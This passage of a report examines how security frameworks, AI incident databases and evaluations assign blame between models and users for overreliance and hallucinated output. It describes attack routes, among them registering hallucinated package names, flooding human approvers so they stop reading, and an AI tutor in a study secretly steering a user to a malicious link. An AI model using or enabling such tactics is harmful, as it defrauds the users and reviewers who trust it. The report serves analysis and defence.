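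The manager accepted a wrong recommendation, so under the old title "Overreliance" her conduct would have been the weakness. Under ASI09 her trust is the target, much as an employee's trust is in a phishing email. The new title gives an investigator a reason to ask what she saw and who arranged for her to see it, though it does not settle whether she should have phoned the supplier.

One event can also fall under several names in OWASP's lists. If an agent invents a package name and installs the package itself, the invented name belongs under "Misinformation" and the agent's freedom to install packages under "Excessive Agency". If the agent instead persuades a programmer to approve a malicious package, ASI09 could also apply. None of these labels is wrong, but each directs attention to a different party.

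Under "Excessive Agency", the blame falls on the deployer. The entry covers damaging actions regardless of why the model went wrong, and Respan gives the root causes as too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy, which are all part of the deployment configuration. OWASP moved the entry from sixth place to third in 2026. Only "Unbounded Consumption", which covers runaway use of computing resources, rose further, by four places. According to Invicti, the match between votes and incidents was clearer for the rise of "Excessive Agency" than for the other changes.

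The edition's general advice has the same emphasis. Invicti quotes OWASP's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model fails. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that this approach moves the problem to a part of the system that security teams can control, since a permission can be a fixed rule even when the model's behaviour varies. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize agreed in principle but feared that companies would respond by adding another approval step. If a person must approve, that step depends on the same trust that ASI09 describes.

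### Frameworks that separate the two

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoided choosing between the model and the user. Its Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), published in July 2024, lists twelve risks. One is "confabulation", NIST's term for hallucination, defined as confidently stated false content that may mislead users. Another is "human-AI configuration", which covers arrangements and interactions that lead people into automation bias, over-reliance, emotional entanglement or an unreasonable aversion to using the system. The package case fits under both. NIST also tags its suggested actions with the risks they address, and one action can carry several tags, so the same safeguard can apply to both risks.

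Another advantage of the word "configuration" is that it covers over-reliance caused by how someone else arranged the work, as at the company that let its staff install packages without approval. A drawback of NIST's separate entries is that they don't show when a particular harm required both risks. Anyone who counts incidents by risk must either count that harm twice or choose one entry.

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, divided failures into security and safety in its *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (April 2025). Safety failures include hallucinations and cases in which an agent tells users too little for them to give meaningful consent. But "human-in-the-loop bypass", in which an attacker gets round the person who is supposed to approve an action, is a security failure. An attacker can do this by sending a reviewer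 so many requests that she stops reading them.

Two identical clicks on an "approve" button can therefore belong to different categories, depending on why the person clicked. Separate categories are more informative than a single entry for overreliance because the two cases need different remedies. Limiting the number of requests would help an exhausted reviewer, while a clearer description of the action would help an uninformed one. However, logs seldom record the reason for an approval, which is needed to classify it.

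In separate guidance for product builders, Microsoft does treat overreliance as a problem in its own right, and as a design problem. It aims for systems that help users accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. This defines appropriate reliance by the outcome, the approach Fok criticised. Microsoft limits its framework to systems that draw on a reliable data source, which users can check outputs against, and concedes that nobody has solved the problem.

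MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the non-profit research organisation MITRE, has no category for reliance itself. It describes what attackers do, so it does not cover a user who believes a wrong answer when no attacker is involved. Several of its techniques still depend on reliance. Attackers can search for things that a model tends to invent, and one technique is to publish a real package, website or email address that matches an invented one. Another is to manipulate the parts of a model's answer that readers tend to trust, such as its citations. ATLAS lists the victim's part under "user execution", the general term for attacks that need someone to run something.

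In the package case, an analyst using ATLAS would record the attacker's search, the upload and the programmer's command as steps in one attack, without having to decide whether the programmer had been careless. If the package had been wrong but not malicious and had corrupted the shop's invoices, the analyst would have nothing to record.

### Is reliance a security weakness?

An attacker can plan around people's reliance on a model, which is a good reason to call that reliance a security weakness. Different models invent some of the same package names, so an attacker can predict some of the names that models will suggest and wait for a programmer to accept one. Security engineers already treat other predictable human behaviour as a weakness. They assume that some employees will click on a phishing link, and they limit the damage a single click can do.

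OWASP's medical chatbot is a harder case because the scenario has no attacker. The patients suffer because the product gives bad advice, which many people would call poor quality. Lambros and Wilson suggest that some voters may have similarly ranked misinformation low because many of the incidents show harm that an AI produced but no vulnerability inside a language model.

Requiring that a vendor be able to patch a vulnerability would exclude prompt injection, which OWASP has ranked first in every edition. Prompt injection has no version number or patch, and often no vendor agrees that anything is broken, as RockCyber notes. So a person's trust shouldn't be ruled out as a vulnerability just because nobody can patch it.

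Calling overreliance a training problem has more practical consequences, because it makes users and their employers responsible for preventing it. Training can help when a person reads the output and has a check that works. It does little for a programmer told only to confirm that a package exists, and nothing when no one reads the output. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body that still treats overreliance as a separate risk, warns that overreliance matters more when outputs trigger actions through automated workflows. Training users also leaves the model and the system's design unchanged, and Ibrahim and colleagues count both among the causes of overreliance.

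The security label therefore fits better when an attacker could profit from predictable acceptance of a model's output, as with invented packages, than when the only problem is a wrong answer, as with the chatbot. Retrieval, automatic validation and limits on what an agent may do can help in both cases, so engineers can build them before settling the classification. Inside a company, however, the label often determines which department has to act. A risk without a category can be left off the audit checklist, as Trey Ford said of invented packages. If OWASP removed "Misinformation" from its list on the grounds that it is a quality problem, a company with a security team but nobody responsible for the accuracy of its AI might leave the risk to the user.

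## How do incident databases record who failed?

Most of the incidents that OWASP counted came from lists of software flaws, which would seldom include a lawyer citing a case that an AI made up. AI incident databases collect reports of harm, so they should be a better place to find cases in which someone acted on a wrong answer, provided they record what the person did as well as what the system did.

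The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, bringing the numbering to 1,618.

### From news stories to a record

Experts and members of the public submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database. Editors decide whether each report describes an incident and combine those about the same event into a single record. An event qualifies if it involves an AI system and someone alleges harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The editors do not have to show that the system caused the harm. That would mean determining whether the harm would have happened without the system (the but-for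 test), which Paeth and colleagues warn may be impossible.

The basic record contains a title, a description, a date, and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. It has no field for the cause. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found the same gap in AIAAIC, the collection that supplied OWASP's news reports.

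*Incident 541* in the AI Incident Database is a well-known case of a lawyer trusting false output. In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, and a court filing included cases ChatGPT had made up. The database's editors gathered 58 reports. They list OpenAI as the developer, Schwartz and his colleague Peter LoDuca as the deployers, and both lawyers and their client, Roberto Mata, as the people harmed.

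The record has no separate field for users, so it lists the two lawyers as deployers. It also lists them among the system's victims. It omits their firm, which could have set rules for checking citations. The record is a fair list of who was involved, but it does not identify who failed.

### Three schemes for labelling the cause

Outside groups add that judgement later, using their own labelling schemes. The database hosts three schemes, and AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* makes each group responsible for its own. Only the MIT labels appear on the *Mata* record. The table shows those labels and where the case would probably fit in the other two schemes.

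| Scheme | What the labels cover | *Mata v. Avianca* |
|---|---|---|
| CSET AI Harm Taxonomy | Whether harm is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour; how autonomously the system worked | Direct link arguable; a human chose whether to use the output |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | The system's goal, technology and technical failures | Probably "Misinformation Generation Hazard" |
| MIT causal taxonomy | The main cause (human, AI or other), intent and timing | AI, unintentional, post-deployment |
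| MIT domain taxonomy | One of about two dozen kinds of risk | False or misleading information |

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* gives the definition of AI harm used by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The definition requires that someone or something experience a harm directly linked to a consequence of an AI system's behaviour. Whether *Mata* meets it could depend on the word "directly". An annotator might decide that the invented cases led directly to the harm, or that Schwartz's decision to use them broke the link. Under the second interpretation, this would not be an AI harm, although it would not have happened without the AI's error.

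CSET's annotators also record how much a human was involved. At level 1, nobody oversees the system while it operates. At level 2, a person watches and can override it, and at level 3, the system makes suggestions that a person chooses to follow. The shop's programmer would be at level 3, and the coding agents that tried to install "react-codeshift" without review would be at level 1. This field comes closest of any in the three schemes to describing the deployment configuration, but it doesn't show whether the person at level 3 had the time or information to choose well. By 2024, CSET's labels covered only 214 incidents.

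The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme is meant for engineers who want to know what went wrong inside a system. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023), experts inferred technical causes from press reports and marked each label as "known" or "potential". They found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident in the first 41 incidents, and about half of all their labels were potential. The scheme can therefore record several causes for one incident, but only technical ones. An annotator could give *Mata* the label "Misinformation Generation Hazard", which the AI Incident Database lists as a known failure in 36 incidents, but the scheme has no label for a lawyer who did not check the model's output.

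Pittaras and McGregor planned to bring in experts on human factors later. Both also worked on the paper by Paeth and colleagues, which concedes that the scheme poorly fits incidents without a technical failure. Some cases of misplaced reliance involve no such failure, as when a system works as designed but people use it for a job it was never meant to do.

The MIT causal taxonomy comes closest to recording who failed, because its "entity" field contains whichever party appears to be the main cause. The field allows only one choice, so anyone who fills it in has to pick one cause over the others. But the options don't separate the model's failures from the user's, because "human" covers poor choices of training data and malicious design as well as improper use, so developers and users can get the same label. In *Mata*, "human" would be defensible if the fault lay with Schwartz, and equally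 defensible if ChatGPT invented cases because of how OpenAI trained it.

The domain taxonomy has a category for the user's part, subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use". It covers trusting or relying on AI systems in ways that lead to dependence, unsuitable relationships or harm in critical situations such as medical emergencies. Subdomain 3.1, "False or misleading information", covers AI systems that inadvertently produce incorrect information, and notes that people who make decisions based on false beliefs can come to harm. *Mata* fits both descriptions but could receive only one label, which was 3.1. The same label was given to the record of Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer who also cited invented cases, and to Incident 709, which concerns a litigant without a lawyer. The choice is reasonable, since much of the definition of 5.1 seems to concern chatbot companions, but a researcher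 who searches the database for incidents labelled as overreliance will miss all three.

### What the MIT labels add up to

A language model assigns the labels in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced the tool, and the tracker now uses a version run by the company Arcola AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports in *How is AI harming us?* that 1,600 incidents have been classified. About half are labeled "intentional", according to the Initiative.

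The AI Incident Database displays a smaller set of these labels, with exact counts for 988 incidents.

| Field | Label | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |

An incident with "AI" as its main cause did not necessarily involve an error by a model, so the table doesn't show that the model was at fault in seven cases out of ten. The table has 416 intentional incidents, but only 281 "human" incidents and 8 "other" incidents. Even if all 289 of those were intentional, at least 127 incidents must combine "AI" with "intentional". The definitions allow this combination, for instance when someone programs an AI system to deceive. Many of the 127 may be deepfakes and scams, in which a person used the system to do harm and the system worked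 as that person wished.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents labeled "human" rose every year from 2021 to 2025, but so did the shares of intentional harm and of fraud and scams. In an earlier version of its *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. The increase in "human" causes therefore probably reflects more reports of criminals and is weak evidence about careless users.

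Overreliance accounts for few of the recorded incidents. The five largest of the seven risk domains contain 948 of the 988 incidents. The other two, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm, contain the remaining 40, so at most 4% of incidents can carry the overreliance label. That share may have grown since then. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) found that reports in the human-computer interaction domain, which include delusions linked to chatbots, increased in 2025.

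### Do labellers agree about the cause?

The totals for "human" and "AI" are less meaningful if the label depends heavily on who assigns it. CSET has two annotators label each incident independently. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate differences between annotators, and they give no rate of agreement.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), a pilot study, comes closest to providing a published rate. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents, labelled them separately, and then resolved their differences to produce a consensus. The Initiative compared labels from eight language models with that consensus. On the causal taxonomy, every model matched the consensus more often than the two reviewers had matched each other.

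That score is weaker support for the "entity" labels than it seems, because it pools ratings of entity, intent and timing. Timing is easy to rate, since about 97% of the 988 incidents in the database's own set are post-deployment. A model that always answered "post-deployment" would get nearly all the timing ratings right, and those are a third of the total. A good pooled score could therefore hide frequent disagreement about whether a human or an AI was the main cause. Ten incidents is also a very small sample. The reviewers' agreement score for severity of harm was 0.31, which counts as only fair.

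The study required one category per taxonomy. The Initiative suggests that future models could instead score each category's relevance, in which case *Mata* could score highly for both misinformation and overreliance.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an automated incident monitor. Each entry has a short written explanation of why the event counts as an incident, rather than an entity field. When lawyers for the insurer State Farm filed invented citations, the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026) said that the AI system "malfunctioned by hallucinating false case law". When lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority did much the same, the OECD's *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025) called it "misuse" and mentioned the firm's failure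 to verify the output.

The difference may be justified, because State Farm's lawyers used a tool made for legal research, which a lawyer has more grounds to trust than ChatGPT. It may also be an accident of phrasing. A prose explanation can include both the invented case and the missing check, as the Chicago entry does, but such explanations are hard to count.

### Searching for overreliance directly

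Ibrahim and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for overreliance alone instead of using the MIT categories. They had three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) label each of 1,339 incidents yes or no for overreliance, based on its title and description. They counted an incident only if all three labels were yes, which left 147 incidents, or 11%.

That is nearly three times the highest share possible under the MIT labels. The two sets of incidents differ, and so do the question formats. Yes-or-no questions allow an incident to be recorded as involving both a hallucination and overreliance, while the MIT classifier can assign only one of the two.

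The count also depends on the instructions given to the models. Ibrahim and colleagues told them to include users who "did not question or verify AI outputs that turned out to be wrong". This wording includes users who couldn't have caught the error with a reasonable check, so it covers more than strict overreliance.

The exclusions included AI systems that "simply made errors", with no overreliance by a human. Without this rule, almost every harmful mistake would count. But the models were given only a title and a short description, so the result depends on what an editor chose to mention. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and the patient follows it without asking a doctor. The models will probably count the incident if the description includes what the patient did, and will probably exclude it if the description mentions only the advice.

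The instructions also excluded malicious use and people deceived by content they did not know was AI-generated. A father who sends money after hearing a clone of his daughter's voice has acted on false AI output, but it would be odd to say he relied on an AI system when he did not know one was involved. The rule is harder to apply when the victim knows she is using AI and an attacker has interfered with it, as with the manager who approved a payment on her finance assistant's advice. The models would be instructed both to exclude her case as malicious use and to include it because she did not verify the output. The programmer's malicious package raises the same difficulty.

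This second exclusion lowers the percentage as well as the count. Scams and deepfakes remain among the 1,339 incidents, but few can be among the 147 overreliance incidents. If about half of all incidents are deliberate, as in the tracker, overreliance accounts for roughly 22% of the rest. More scam reports would also reduce overreliance's share of the total, even if people over-relied on AI as often as before.

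To test the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. The paper describes the sample as half positive, but its table shows that the models labeled 37% positive, and only 37% fits the other results. If 37% is correct, the researcher confirmed 26 of the models' 37 positives and found 11 more positives among the 63 incidents the models had labeled negative.

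If those rates held for the whole set, the models would have wrongly included about 44 incidents and missed about 208. The total by the researcher's standard would then be around 311, more than twice the published count. This estimate is rough because it relies on one person's judgement of a sample that the paper describes inconsistently, but it suggests that requiring three models to agree produces an undercount. Ibrahim and colleagues regard the labels as good enough for describing trends but not for stronger claims.

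### What news reports leave out

Better labels could not supply facts missing from the reports. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Reports often name the most visible party. When a scam circulates on Facebook, Atherton said, reports implicate Facebook's owner, Meta, but do not identify the tool used to make the scam. The developer is unknown in more than a third of the incidents since 2023.

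Most of the 58 headlines about *Mata* focus on the lawyer, and none mentions OpenAI or his firm. A lawyer apologising to a judge makes a better story than a law firm's procedures for checking citations. One headline is about him blaming ChatGPT, and another is a plea to stop blaming ChatGPT for a bad brief. The classifier still chose "AI" as the main cause, so the labels do not simply repeat the emphasis of the press.

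Selective reporting probably distorts the picture more. When someone notices an invented case and deletes it, there is usually no news story, so the databases cannot show how often people's checks succeed. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* adds that raw counts depend on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. A rise in reported overreliance could come from any of these, so it is not by itself evidence that people have become less careful.

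News reports also rarely explain what the person could see, stop or undo. Paeth and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot find out how a system was set up, and that even a deployer's logs may be inadequate. Aviation investigators use a more demanding model, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* describes its four levels of causes: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation.

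In the online shop case, the programmer's command would belong to the first level, any time pressure to the second, and the shop's decision to let staff install packages without approval to the third or fourth. An investigator with access to the shop could fill in all four levels. A journalist covering the theft would probably hear about the command first and might never learn that the shop had no approval step.

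## Do evaluations test the model, the user or the two together?

Researchers running an evaluation can record details that news reports of incidents seldom include, such as what the user typed and how often people caught an error. But they have to choose what to score, and that choice affects who appears to be at fault when the result is bad.

Most evaluations of wrong answers take one of three forms. Many score a system's answers without involving users. Some show people answers that include mistakes and record how often people accept the mistakes. Others give people a task and a system to help with it, then score the result they produce together.

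The three kinds of evaluation cover different parts of the formula for expected harm. Scoring the model's answers estimates the chance that an output is wrong, while recording whether users accept them estimates the chance that someone acts on a wrong one. Scoring the user and model together reflects both, as well as how often people ignore correct answers, which the formula leaves out. None of the three covers how much harm an error does unless the researchers also judge how serious each error is.

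### Scoring the answers alone

SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark from researchers at Google, is a typical test of factual accuracy. It has 1,000 short questions, each with one agreed answer, such as a name or a date. Another language model compares the tested model's replies with these answers and marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly.

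Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets the other 40 wrong, while the second gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 20. The benchmark gives the first model a score of 60 and the second 66.7, so a model that halves its wrong answers by declining to guess gains only 6.7 points.

A wrong answer generally gets the same mark whether the model states it flatly or adds that it is unsure. The score is therefore a good guide to harm only if readers are equally likely to accept any wrong answer and each one would do them the same amount of harm.

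Some models get nearly perfect scores on this kind of test. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of a sample of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 81.7% for the majority answer of small groups of people. When a model makes so few errors, the harm they cause depends mostly on whether anyone notices them.

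Questions about voting are harder, because rules differ between states and deadlines change. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The testers used questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

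The second figure partly accounts for the harm an error could do, because it separates dangerous errors from trivial ones. About four in ten of the wrong answers were classed as dangerous. Neither figure measures how many voters believed an answer or acted on it.

McQue's NPR article *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that, on voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic replied that the testers had run some of the tests through its API, the interface developers use to connect their own software to the model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore not have been active. The nonprofit said it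 had compared Claude's API answers with those on the website and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is about how the model was set up. A developer who uses the API may get the model without the instructions and tools that the company adds on its own website. One of those tools, web search, matters a lot for questions about deadlines. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic explains that Claude learns from a fixed dataset and can find recent information when web search is on. The company tested whether more than 600 election prompts triggered a search. If search was off during part of the nonprofit's test, some outdated answers may have come from the set-up as much as from the model.

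In that case the error rate would be weaker evidence about Claude's website, but it would still matter to voters who use another company's app built on the API without search. If the nonprofit's comparison is right, the objection makes little difference. Anthropic also encourages people to verify important answers in official sources, and a score for answers alone cannot measure whether they do.

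A test without real users still relies on the testers' assumptions about how users behave. NPR also asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined at first. When the reporters said they were "in a hurry", four of the five produced lists of candidates. OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit that response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that such requests appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in a sample from one week in September. Without disputing that the lists appeared, both companies questioned how often an ordinary person would see one. A benchmark cannot measure that frequency, because the people who create it choose the questions.

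### Counting the errors that people accept

To measure overreliance, researchers can have people answer questions with and without an AI's help, then separate the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. People are using good advice if they do better with help on the questions the AI got right, and the AI is causing mistakes if they do worse with help on the questions it got wrong.

Xu and colleagues used this method on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, since a human check should be most valuable there. The questions came from tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. One group of participants answered without help from the study's model. Another saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. The table gives both groups' accuracy on 122 questions.

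| GPT-5-mini's own answer | Questions | Without the suggestions | With two suggestions | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |

The improvement was statistically significant where the model was right (p = 0.006) but not where it was wrong (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's answers made people over-rely on them.

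The table is weaker evidence of this than it first appears. On the questions the model got wrong, people who saw its suggestions did no worse than people who didn't, so on average the suggestions did not replace right answers with wrong ones. The two changes are 12.1 points apart, but a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range of about −2 to 26 points for that gap, so they may not differ. People in the comparison group could also use AI, because the instructions let participants consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively.

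The record of what people did with the suggestions is more direct. Participants adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. The 61% is too high to use as the acceptance rate in the harm formula. People who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong were still correct 22% of the time, presumably because the model's second answer was sometimes right. Without those cases, about 48% of responses repeated a wrong suggestion. That rate is high, but the questions were unusually hard and the participants were paid non-experts.

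Xu and colleagues also looked for questions on which the suggestions had misled people. Among all 191 low-confidence questions, they found 15 that most people got right without the suggestions and most got wrong after seeing two incorrect ones. On 18 others, most people were right even though both suggestions were wrong. Only about three people in each group answered each question, so some of these results are probably due to chance.

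Their explanation is that people weigh the effort of checking. A suggestion helped when it made checking easier, for example by giving readers of a long story a specific idea to look for. It did harm on tedious problems, where accepting it saved people from having to reason carefully. This complicates blame, because someone who accepts a wrong answer that takes a minute to check counts the same as someone who accepts one that only a chemist could have spotted.

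### Measuring reliance in a conversation

These experiments record one answer to one question, and the three established measures of reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues describe need a similar set-up. Researchers can count how often people's final answers agree with the AI's, although some people would have given the same answer anyway. They can record answers before and after the advice and count how many people switch. For numerical answers, they can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, so the weight is 0.5.

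Conversations with a chatbot seldom have a before and an after. A programmer may ask for code, keep half of it, request changes and then write the rest in the model's style. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can rely on one sentence of an answer and reject the next, and that questions about careers or relationships may have no correct answer to compare with. They propose three changes:

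- Researchers should measure reliance at several levels and over time. They could calculate how much of the model's text survives in the final version, or whether an early suggestion shapes the user's later decisions.
- They should judge outcomes instead of outputs, by asking whether the user achieved their goal. For advice, this may mean waiting days or weeks.
- They should add other measures, such as whether people open the cited sources, how confident they feel and how their acceptance changes when researchers plant errors.

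Ibrahim and colleagues suggest defining overreliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. A patient who follows the model's sound advice and stays ill would then have over-relied, which is the problem of hindsight that Fok raised about outcome-based definitions. Their definition of underreliance includes a test of whether relying on the model would have changed the result, but their definition of overreliance does not, so someone who relied on the model and failed counts as over-relying even if they would have failed without it.

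Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by planting errors, because they then know in advance which checks would reveal each one and can record who tries them. They would still have to decide which checks it is reasonable to expect, but they could do so before anyone made a mistake.

### Scoring the person and the system together

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people and chatbots make medical decisions together. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly developing a very severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

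The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups had to use a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose internet search or their own knowledge. Separately, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
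|---|---|---|
| The models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Odds 1.76 times those of people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

If people with chatbots named a relevant condition about a third of the time, the odds ratio implies that the control group did so about 47% of the time. So people were worse at naming conditions with a chatbot than with their usual sources, even though the models could do the task almost perfectly by themselves.

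Correct information was lost at two points in the conversations. When people described the symptoms in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details, though in seven of those 16 the user added more symptoms later. Even when a relevant condition came up, people often left it out of their final answer.

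The case for blaming the users is as good as the case for blaming the models. The models could give the right answers, but users gave them too little information and overlooked correct suggestions. On the other hand, patients don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, so the right one was usually mixed with wrong ones, and users had no easy way to pick it out. In one extreme case, two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

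The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), attributes the risk to the models' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information, whereas the paper's abstract identifies "user interactions" as the challenge. Both descriptions fit the data, because a joint score for model and user shows only that the combination failed.

Whether the user or the model appears to be at fault depends largely on the comparison. Users appear to have used a good tool badly when their results are compared with those of a model that receives the whole scenario, but the model appears to have neglected half of the job, questioning the patient, when it is compared with a doctor. The comparison with the control group assigns no blame to either, but it is the most useful for a health service deciding whether to offer patients a chatbot.

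Calling this result overreliance would be misleading, since many participants ignored a correct suggestion. The study also required them to use a chatbot, so they hadn't chosen to rely on one.

Tests without human users did not predict how well people did with the models. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions matched to a scenario, while people using them scored below 20% on the scenario itself. When language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their success on a given scenario was unrelated to real people's.

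The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better alone. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether such gains would carry over to users. The gap could shrink if newer models also ask better questions, but only another trial with real people would show whether it does.

A joint score can also hide overreliance. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the two suggestions raised people's overall accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The overreliance appears only after separating the questions the model got right from those it got wrong, so anyone who saw only the overall figures would recommend the suggestions.

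Sometimes the way the work is divided causes the failure. Xu and colleagues tried a second kind of help, in which the model split each question into smaller tasks and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to make a user click a malicious link, and the question was whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. The model split this question into ten tasks about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none of them concerned the tutor's behaviour. This method got every deception question tested wrong. Blaming the human participants would be unfair, because nobody had asked them the important question. The model wrote the tasks, but the researchers had let it decide what people would see, as a deployer might in a real product.

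### Incidents that a benchmark could miss

Incident reports offer a rough check on whether evaluations cover the failures that matter. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database and collected 1,331 reported incidents involving children. They labelled each incident with one main type of failure, the one closest to the harm.

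| Main type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People, organisations and the context of use | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and handling of data | 59 | 4% |

The largest group includes 146 incidents labelled "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". Anthropomorphic design makes a system seem human. Hallucination accounts for only 47 incidents, all in the group for the model's behaviour.

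Jiao and colleagues argue that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm. Their example is a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Safety tests usually score one reply at a time, but a long conversation like this can do harm even if no single reply breaks a rule. This is a strong argument for testing long conversations.

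The counts are weaker evidence against benchmarks, because the researchers ran none and don't know how the systems in these incidents would have scored. A low number of model failures might mean that tests and filters are working, since an error that a developer fixes before release never becomes an incident. In many of the incidents, people used AI to make sexual images of children, and the accuracy of the system's answers was not the problem.

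The 146 cases are 11% of the total. Ibrahim and colleagues found the same share of overreliance in the AI Incident Database, but the two figures are not comparable because Jiao and colleagues had to choose one main failure for each incident. Their label also combines something a child does with something a company designs, so readers cannot tell from the 146 cases which was more common.

The single label causes problems elsewhere too. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers classed this as a reliability failure in the system, although they note that nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded. Another reader could just as easily have called it a failure of oversight. The labellers' agreement on types of failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is at the bottom of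 the range that supports even tentative conclusions, and the researchers treat these findings as provisional.

### What developers measure before release

AI companies publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 warned, in a section on overreliance, that users might become less watchful as the model improved, because its mistakes would be rarer and harder to notice. OpenAI had trained the model to express doubt, but the card noted that a cautious manner could lead people to trust the model more. The card gave no figure for how often people accepted GPT-4's wrong answers.

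Later cards had more figures, mostly about the models' answers. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 reported how many factual errors the model made and how often it was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. Google's 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro included a score on SimpleQA Verified. These results help developers estimate the chance of a wrong answer, but not how many users would act on one.

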